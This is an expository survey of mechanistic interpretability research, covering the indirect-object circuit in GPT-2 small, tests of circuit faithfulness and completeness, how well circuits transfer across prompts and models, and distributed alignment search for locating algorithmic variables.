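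McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found a more general explanation in *Copy Suppression* by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. So a head that seemed to hurt the model's performance on one narrow task is useful on text in general.

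### The heads that steer attention

A head's attention depends on its queries and keys. Mary's name appears before anything in the sentence shows that she is the answer, so the key at her position probably carries little useful information. To find out why the name movers attend to Mary and not to John, Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries at the last token.

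Wang and colleagues found four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which they call S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John". In the intact model, these heads therefore suppress attention to the subject.

The S-inhibition heads could suppress John in two ways. They could pass on a token signal, which amounts to "avoid John", or a position signal, which amounts to "avoid the place where the first John stands". In normal sentences the two always agree. To separate them, Wang and colleagues built sentences in which one signal changed and the other did not, and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences into the original. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same repeated name as the original, but the names have changed places. It therefore keeps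 the token signal and inverts the position signal. These are the resulting logit differences:

| Token signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With only the token signal inverted, the model still prefers Mary. With only the position signal inverted, it switches to John. Adding two separate effects reproduces the table fairly well:

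logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for an inverted one, and the token variable is 0 for a random name. The formula's average error is 7% of the normal logit difference, and its predictions are slightly too low in all six cases. Position has more than twice as much effect as the name.

The content of the position signal was less clear. Lengthening the opening moved both occurrences of John by the same amount and left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper that breaks activations down into learned features, suggests that the signal instead encodes whether the repeated name comes before or after the "and" that joins the two names.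 Lengthening the opening doesn't change that order either, so the original test could not distinguish the two explanations.

### The heads that notice the repetition

The S-inhibition heads act at the last token and attend mainly to the second "John", but they largely pass on the position of the first "John". Some earlier head must therefore have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" revealed four heads with a clear effect.

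Two of these heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate-token heads. When the input is a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat, both are among the three heads that attend most to the earlier copy of the current token.

The other two heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to "went", the token just after the first "John", as induction heads would. The researchers looked for the previous-token heads that supply them by patching paths into their keys at "went", and found 2.2 and 4.11. On the random sequences, 2.2 and 4.11 attend to the previous token more than any other heads do. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are among the five strongest at finding the token to copy, and among the 20 that raise its score the most.

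In the toy model, an induction head at the second "John" would raise the probability of "went". Here, the induction and duplicate-token heads mainly pass the position of the earlier "John" to the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with a changed position signal. The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept the positions, the fall was less than 8% as large. The S-inhibition heads presumably get the name itself from the second "John", which they attend to.

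There is less evidence for this stage than for the name movers. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check in the weights that the duplicate-token heads match identical tokens and copy positions. They also did not work out how an induction head's output comes to encode a position. Three further heads (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9) affect the S-inhibition heads' keys, but their attention is more diffuse, and the researchers only suppose that these heads strengthen the position signal.

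| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | find the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | find the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | turn the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | copy "Mary" to the output |
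| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | contribute more when the name movers are missing |

The circuit has 26 heads, although Wang and colleagues gave the number as 28 in an earlier abstract. It includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position in the model.

### What the toy models had supplied

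The search relied heavily on the 2021 work on toy models. Because that work had separated where a head attends from what it copies, the researchers knew which tests to run on each head. Induction and previous-token heads were already known, and a test for them on random tokens already existed. One head can feed another's queries, keys or values. Only the connection through keys had mattered much in the two-layer toy model, but GPT-2 small uses all three on this task. Previous-token heads feed the induction heads' keys, duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads' values, and S-inhibition heads feed the name movers' queries.

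Nothing in the toy models suggested that induction heads could serve as pointers, or that some heads would lower the right answer's logit. Wang and colleagues found another surprise when they checked whether they had missed any name movers.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, they found that other heads now wrote the answer. The negative name movers also lowered the logit difference less, and head 10.7 began to raise it. Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest new effect that did not already belong to another class, and called them backup name movers. Four of these attend and copy much as name movers do, two attend equally to both names, and the other two attend mainly to John.

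Removing one part at a time can therefore badly understate what each part does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their setup, removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects. They then ranked every head by how much more important it became once the name movers were removed. The ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

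Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation, because this training technique randomly switches off parts of the network and so might encourage redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in language models trained without dropout. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from models of several families and sizes, running on ordinary text, and found that later parts usually made up for some of the loss. The amount varied widely from prompt to prompt and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect.

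For the indirect-object task, McDougall and colleagues traced part of the compensation to copy suppression. If nothing has predicted "Mary", the negative name movers have nothing to suppress. By their measure, this accounts for 39% of the compensation. The backup heads, by contrast, attend more to a name when the name movers are not already copying it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the backup heads already counteract the name movers in the intact model, and that ablation removes the signal they counteract rather than switching them on. They paired each sentence with a copy with the two names swapped. Then they moved the output of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from its normal value to its value on the paired sentence, and measured what ten heads in the last two layers contributed at each step. A head that switched on only when the name movers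 failed would show a flat line and then a rise. Seven of the ten heads instead followed a nearly straight line, contributing less to the right answer as the name movers' signal grew stronger. Head 10.7 responded about seven times as strongly as the next strongest head.

This fits what McDougall and colleagues had found about attention, and it makes "backup" a slightly misleading name. However, the test is small, and the new points used to check each line lay between the points used to fit it. They show that the response is smooth but do not rule out a gentle curve. The method also could not test the two backup heads in layer 9, the same layer as the name movers.

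### Three tests for a circuit

The backup heads also showed that a circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still omit parts of the mechanism, so Wang and colleagues set three criteria. In these criteria, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is mean ablated. C∖K is the circuit with the set of heads K also removed.

The first criterion is faithfulness, which asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

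|F(M) − F(C)| should be small

The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, so Wang and colleagues report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. A table in their appendix implies a logit difference of 2.62 for the same circuit, which would be only 74%, and they do not explain the discrepancy. F is also an average, so a circuit can score well even if its logit difference is higher than the model's on some sentences and lower on others.

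To see why faithfulness is not enough, imagine a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, running side by side, and succeeds if either one does. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet it is only half the explanation. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when both suffer the same damage:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in C

If the proposed circuit in the example is C₁ and K is all of C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the model still succeeds through C₂. The difference is therefore large, which shows that the proposed circuit omits C₂.

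Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including parts that do nothing. Every head v in the circuit must make a difference in at least one situation:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large for some set K that does not contain v

If the proposed circuit contains both C₁ and C₂, removing any one part of C₁ has no effect, because C₂ still produces the behaviour. When K is all of C₂, the same removal breaks the behaviour, so each part passes the test.

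All 26 heads passed the minimality test, though some only barely. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing the backup head 9.0, in the setting where it mattered most, lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41, a drop of about 1% of the model's normal logit difference.

Completeness is much harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit did well on both tests. They then used a greedy search to look for subsets on which it did badly. Starting from an empty set, the search drew ten random heads from the circuit at each step and added the one whose removal changed the incompleteness score most. It found sets for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit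 difference. (The match with the faithfulness figure is a coincidence.) One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mixed several classes, the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

A good faithfulness score does not show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler, "naive" circuit of 13 heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and two each of the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, a better faithfulness score than that of the circuit with twice as many heads. But it no longer matched the model when the researchers removed a whole class of heads from both. Without the name movers, the full model performed almost as well as before, while the naive circuit failed because it had no backup heads. Under the greedy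 search, however, both circuits did about equally badly. The larger circuit therefore accounts better for the ordinary forms of redundancy, but neither circuit is complete.

Gong and colleagues later tested their ranking of heads by checking whether it could find the backup heads missing from the naive circuit. Adding the heads it selected reduced their measure of incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. One of the original researchers applied a stricter test, causal scrubbing, to the 26-head circuit and recovered about half of the logit difference.

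### Sentences built to fool the model

If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating Mary as well should make it err more often. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Prefers the wrong name |
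|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that not just any extra sentence would have done the damage. The experiment also tests a prediction about behaviour, which does not depend on how heads are ablated. Still, Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without the circuit, given enough effort. According to the companion post, one of them spent an hour thinking about it.

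When both names occur twice, the three-step algorithm has no name left to output, yet the model still prefers Mary in more than three quarters of the sentences. Part of the model's mechanism must therefore lie outside that algorithm. Wang and colleagues noticed that on these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis does not cover.

### What the circuit leaves out

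The circuit consists only of attention heads, and all tests of it left the MLP layers working normally. Wang and colleagues focused on attention because only attention can move a name from one position to another. Their brief look at the MLP layers suggests that the circuit leaves out a lot. Ablating the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference. Ablating any single later layer had little effect, but ablating all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model preferred John. Testing these layers only one at a time would therefore have been misleading, as it would have been for the name movers.

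The researchers also did not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, but suspect that many components each contribute a little. They had no good explanation for why the logit difference varies between sentences, with a standard deviation of about 40%. Different templates may use slightly different circuits, in which case the 26 heads are only the ones most active on average.

Early evidence that the circuit exists in larger models was slight. A preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again found a small number of heads that directly affect the output, but some of them did not attend to either name. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, published in 2023, reproduced the main steps in GPT-2 medium. The notable difference was that a negative head contributed most to the right answer, apparently because it directly lowers the score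 of "John".

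## Does a circuit hold for other prompts, other methods and other models?

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit on sentences from 15 templates. Some interpretability researchers object that explaining a real model on such a narrow set may teach little more than explaining a toy model trained on the same sentences. The toy model even has an advantage, because researchers can check an explanation against all its training data. A real language model stores many features in overlapping directions (superposition), so ordinary text may activate features and circuits that the templates don't, and an explanation that fits the templates could be misleading.

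One reply is that real models build narrow behaviours out of general parts. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses repeated words in ordinary web text as well as names in the template sentences, and a toy model trained only on the templates would probably not develop such a head. If so, the parts of a circuit should also appear in other tasks and models. But "the same circuit" can mean the same algorithm, the same kinds of heads, or the same particular heads and connections. Different kinds of heads, connected differently, could implement the same algorithm.

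### New wordings of the same task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the prompts. For the indirect-object task, they added a third person or replaced the names with single letters. They also varied the prompts for addition, for completing a repeated sequence (the induction task) and for entity binding, where the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains.

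The researchers made 32 variants and studied GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model did badly. For each variant, they searched for a circuit that kept 5% of the model's connections, then tested that circuit on a related variant. They counted a failure if the circuit did worse on the related variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain.

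| Task | Pairs where both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The induction task did best, although it had only three variants. The indirect-object task did worst, and in GPT-2 small itself none of the seven pairs transferred in both directions.

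These counts make the circuits look more different than they are. A small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the noise, and a circuit may transfer in only one direction because one variant needs everything the other needs and something more. Even pairs of circuits that failed in both directions had a median overlap of 0.45 (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit), against 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Some drops in faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model, were large, though. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first item in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

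A high faithfulness score does not reveal such differences. Rai and colleagues showed this by searching for one circuit in Llama on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the circuits found on each task alone. Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Only 28% of the mixed circuit's connections belonged to both of the separate circuits, and nearly all the rest belonged to one of them, so the search had joined two mechanisms.

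Their remedy is to group the prompts by which connections matter on each one, then search for a circuit in each group. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, this grouping mostly separated the two variants without using variant labels. The circuits found on the groups also divided clearly by variant in four of those pairs, while circuits found on random groups showed some division in two. On the other pairs the method was not consistently better than random grouping, so for now it is mainly useful for suggesting where to look for a second mechanism.

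### Parts that every task needs

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a circuit contains the same parts from one prompt to the next (consistency) and whether removing it hurts performance on its own task more than on other tasks (specificity). They used 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including indirect objects, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

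For each prompt, they ranked a model's parts by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. A task's common circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its prompts. They did this twice, first with whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts, then with single MLP neurons. The ranges below cover two methods of estimating importance.

| Measure | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
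|---|---|---|
| Consistency: median share of one prompt's circuit that lies in the task's common circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Specificity: extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7–5.4 points | 27–29 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were therefore consistent but hardly specific, and circuits of neurons were the reverse. In Llama-3.2-3B, the common circuits of all six tasks shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text.

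Shared parts are limited evidence that a circuit is general. The 2023 work that reproduced the main steps of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium also found that 78% of the circuit's heads are used in a task about the colours of objects. Li and Subramani, who cite that figure, point out that such overlap could mean the two tasks share an algorithm, or only that the model needs those parts for almost anything. To distinguish these explanations, researchers also have to compare the circuit with those of unrelated tasks.

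Their own results are weaker evidence against the GPT-2 circuit than they first appear. In Gemma 2, over 90% of the parts in the circuits found by one of the methods were MLP layers, and removing a whole MLP layer could easily harm every task. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small contains only attention heads, and this experiment cannot show whether those heads are specific to a family of related tasks. Neurons did not explain the indirect-object task any better. Among the neuron circuits, it was the only task for which removing the common neurons left accuracy unchanged.

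### Why GPT-2 small fails on "the keys"

A single word in the template sometimes matters. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 indirect-object sentences. It answered 79.7% correctly, compared with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues had reported.

Most of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues counted a success whenever "Mary" scored higher than "John". Moghadasi and Ghaderi had the model generate text and required the first word to be "Mary". Since the right name has an average probability of only about 49%, some other word can easily come first even when "Mary" is much more likely than "John". The two studies also used different sentences.

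Most of the failures involved "the keys", one of eight objects mentioned in the sentences. The model failed 42 times out of 45 with "the keys" and 19 times out of 255 with the other seven objects. Across five random samples of sentences, the failure rate for "the keys" ranged from 75% to 93%.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected that the failures came from a learned feature that an automatic labelling system had linked to cryptographic keys, because it was strongly active on these sentences. But removing the feature lowered accuracy on them from 6.7% to 4.4%, when it should have raised it if the feature were to blame. The feature was also the best predictor of failure in only one of the five samples. A simpler possibility is that "gave the keys to" is often followed by "the" and a noun, not by a name. The circuit could then still be choosing correctly between Mary and John while the model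 writes something else, and the logit difference would not reveal the failure.

### The ablation is part of the question

Whether a circuit has to explain why the model writes a name at all depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates why with a small transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. At each position, the network computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every input. Replacing that signal with its value on another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection look useless, whereas setting it to zero removes the position information and makes the connection look essential.

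Earlier researchers had tested search methods that swap in activations from other inputs against a reference circuit based on zeroing activations, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used swapping for both the search and the reference circuit, all three methods they tested recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

The same choice arises in the task of identifying indirect objects. Replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves what those sentences share, including the signal that a name should come next. A circuit tested this way only has to determine which name, whereas under zero ablation it must also produce that signal.

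Miller and colleagues then re-tested the 26-head circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87% of the full model's logit difference. The score changed with several decisions that look like technical details:

- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues described particular connections between heads but ablated whole heads outside the circuit. Ablating the connections outside it, at the token positions they had specified, gave a median well over 100%.
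- **Averages or single examples.** Replacing activations with those from one other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average.
- **Positions.** Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, also lowered the score.
- **Order of the names.** The circuit scored higher on sentences that begin "John and Mary" than on those that begin "Mary and John", when John is the giver.
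- **Order of the arithmetic.** Taking a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave a higher figure than averaging the logit differences first.

Some combinations gave scores below zero. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the percentage becomes very large when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. The 87% score therefore depends on the testing procedure as well as the circuit. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues compared used exactly the same procedure, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

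A more recent test shows how misleading zero ablation can be. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options. Zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it, which is the usual evidence that a group matters. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with their values from questions about other capitals had almost no effect. Those activations were nearly constant across the questions, so the model needed the neurons to be on, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried anything about a particular capital, which the comparison with random neurons would not have revealed.

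### Two circuits in one model

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for an indirect-object circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first search. They set everything outside a circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected for two random sets of those sizes.

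Twenty such searches produced circuits that averaged 99.6% accuracy but had only 11 connections in common. The penalty does not explain this, since the circuits from 20 searches without it, run from different random starting points, shared only 20 connections. Chen and colleagues also found pairs of accurate circuits with little overlap for eight other benchmark tasks, and they give a mathematical argument that such alternatives should be expected.

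This is strong evidence against treating one list of connections as the mechanism, but weaker evidence that the model normally runs many separate mechanisms side by side. The circuits only had to rank two names correctly, and a stricter requirement made them more alike. With another search method, the overlap between the least similar pair of circuits rose from 0.064 when the search rewarded only the right answer to 0.340 when the circuit had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

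The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. On its own, this circuit gets the name right 86.7% of the time. Yet head 10.7 is a negative name mover, a head that normally lowers the right answer's score.

A plausible explanation is that the head, with no input to its queries and keys, should attend about equally to every position and lower the score of each name it attends to. The name John appears twice, so its score falls further. If that is correct, the circuit finds the answer by counting names, without using the S-inhibition heads or the name movers. GPT-2's weights make this shortcut possible, but the intact model may not use it.

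Ablations in the full model are inconclusive. Cutting any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. This is unexpected if the connections form a single chain, because cutting one should break it.

Yavuz found similar redundancy on a smaller scale, in three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Each question needed two facts. For example, one question led from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and replaced their activations with those produced by the first half of the question alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as Simba, in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

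Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to change the answer. This happened more often when the model had been less sure of its original answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. The groups also worked on rewordings of the same question but had much weaker effects on other questions. Activations from an unrelated question also substantially lowered the right answer's lead, so part of the effect comes from disruption rather than from inserting "Simba".

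### Larger models and longer training

There is better evidence that a circuit's algorithm carries over than that its list of parts does. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters as they trained on 300 billion tokens. They studied four simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects.

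The functions of individual heads changed during training. In the model with 160 million parameters, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads then performed this function, and the model's performance stayed roughly level. The circuits in larger models changed less during training, but they contained more parts.

The kinds of heads were more stable. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion training tokens in models of different sizes, at about the time the models learned the task. But the 160-million-parameter model used no duplicate-token heads, while the larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads also had the opposite effect on the answer in Pythia from the one they had in GPT-2 small, though they did the same thing in both. In Pythia they helped by lowering the score of "John", much as a negative head does in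 GPT-2 medium.

To test whether the algorithm stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues checked three steps in the models from 160 million parameters up:

1. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads.
2. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers.
3. The name movers and copy-suppression heads determine the answer.

For each step, they compared the damage from ablating the expected heads with the damage from ablating every head that could have contributed to it. The expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for over 70% in the last step. These figures did not change dramatically once the circuit had formed, even while individual heads were changing roles.

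This is the best evidence that the indirect-object algorithm exists outside GPT-2 small. But the three measures can detect only steps that the researchers already expected, and other heads sometimes produced a substantial part of the effect. All the models also belong to one family with the same training data. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might not show the same stability.

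They suggest that self-repair, in which other parts compensate for a missing one, may help keep performance steady while heads change, but they did not test this. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in several model families, but within a single run, with the weights fixed. The heads in Pythia changed over billions of tokens of training, so that kind of self-repair does not necessarily explain why performance stayed steady.

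If models of different sizes share an algorithm, a circuit from a small model might help to find the one in a larger model. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, trained a matrix that converts importance scores for the parts of a small model into scores for the parts of a larger one. They then kept more and more of the larger model's top-ranked parts and averaged the faithfulness over all circuit sizes. These are their best results on a multiple-choice task:

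| From → to | Untrained matrix | Transferred scores | Scores computed directly on the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

In Llama-3, transferred scores are about as good for the 8B model as for the 3B model. Shao and colleagues describe transfer as strongest from 1B to 3B, where it matches the direct method, but the direct method does much worse on the 3B model than on the 8B model. In Qwen-2.5, transfer is weak however it is measured.

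In predictions from the 1B model to the 3B model on the indirect-object task, a matrix trained only on the other five tasks scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for the untrained matrix. Shuffling the small model's scores still gave 0.28, the same as the direct method, so very little of the result depends on which parts mattered in the small model. Training the matrix also uses interventions on the larger model. Even where the predictions succeed, they show that small-model circuits are useful for prediction but don't show that each head has a counterpart in the larger model.

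Which connections matter most can change a lot even when a new model starts from the old one's weights. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models with versions that other researchers had retrained to fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The retrained versions still solved 90% and 88% of the indirect-object problems, down from 96% and 97%. But the overlap between the 1,000 most important connections before and after retraining was only 0.193 in one pair and 0.088 in the other.

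## How were the variables of an algorithm located inside Alpaca?

To choose among their proposed algorithms for Alpaca, Wu and colleagues needed a test of whether a network contains a given variable (an intermediate quantity that an algorithm computes) and a practical way to search for one.

### Swapping a variable

The test comes from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. Here the simple model is the proposed algorithm and the detailed one is the network. An alignment map assigns each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations. If the map is right, changing a variable in the algorithm should affect the answer in the same way as changing the matching activations in the network.

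Researchers check this with interchange interventions. They take two inputs, a base and a source, and run the base with one variable set to the value it had on the source. In the network this is a form of activation patching, but they also make the swap in the algorithm, where they can work out the result beforehand.

Stanford NLP's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023) illustrates this with a network that computes (a + b) × c. Suppose a map assigns a + b to four of its neurons. The base input is (2 + 3) × 4 and the source input is (1 + 2) × 3. In the algorithm, replacing the base's 5 with the source's 3 changes the answer from 20 to 12. The map passes if copying the four neurons' activations from the source run into the base run makes the network output 12. Since 12 is the answer to neither original problem, the network is unlikely to produce it by accident.

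The share of swaps that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the score that Feucht and colleagues used for months and weekdays. If every possible swap passes, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network under that map. Trained networks rarely reach this, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the general theory, uses IIA to measure how close they come. When the only answers are yes and no, even a useless map can score around 50%.

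### Why the search rotates the activations

Early studies of this kind matched each variable to its own group of neurons and tried many groupings. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can go wrong even in a network with two hidden neurons. The network computes "p and q" from inputs x₁ and x₂, which are 1 for true and 0 for false:

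h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means "true", and the network gets all four possible inputs right. The natural guess that h₁ holds p and h₂ holds q fails the following test. In the base input, p is false and q is true. In the source input, both are true. Copying p from the source should make the answer true, but copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

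The algorithm is correct, but the map from its variables to neurons is wrong. The neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°, so each neuron contains a mixture of p and q. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives p and q exactly. Swapping the first rotated coordinate and then rotating the result forward again gives an output of 0.08, which counts as true, as the algorithm predicts.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it:

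1. Rotate the base and source activations with the same matrix R.
2. Overwrite some of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
3. Rotate back and let the rest of the network compute its answer.
4. Compare this with the algorithm's answer, and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Each rotated coordinate is a weighted mixture of neurons, so one neuron can contribute to several variables.

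Geiger and colleagues first used DAS on small networks trained for one task. One three-layer network received four objects and had to classify whether the first pair and the second pair were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first two objects match and whether the last two match, then compares the results. DAS found both variables in the first layer with an IIA of up to 100%, while the best match to groups of whole neurons scored 73%. A further search within the directions for "the first two match" found no separate code for the first object, so the network seems to have computed the relation itself.

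In their other experiment, they fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". DAS found a variable for whether one word implies the other, again with an IIA of 100%. But this time the further search split the variable almost perfectly into codes for the two words. Swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation between them, so the perfect IIA did not show that BERT had already worked out the relation at that point.

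### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS requires the researcher to choose how many rotated coordinates to swap. Swapping too few leaves out part of the variable, while swapping too many transfers other information as well. For activations with 1,024 dimensions, trying every possible number would mean running DAS 1,024 times at each place in the network. Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced for Alpaca, learns the number along with the rotation.

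Boundless DAS gives each variable a stretch of the rotated coordinates and learns where the stretch begins and ends. A mask M determines how much of each coordinate comes from the source. For variable j and coordinate k,

(M_j)_k = sigmoid((k − b_j)/β) × sigmoid((b_{j+1} − k)/β)

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The numbers b_j and b_{j+1} are the learned boundaries of variable j's stretch, and the temperature β sets how blurred they are. Suppose the boundaries are at 0 and 300. At the starting temperature of 50, coordinate 250 takes 73% of its value from the source, and coordinate 350, outside the stretch, takes 27%. At the final temperature of 0.1, the shares are practically 100% and 0%.

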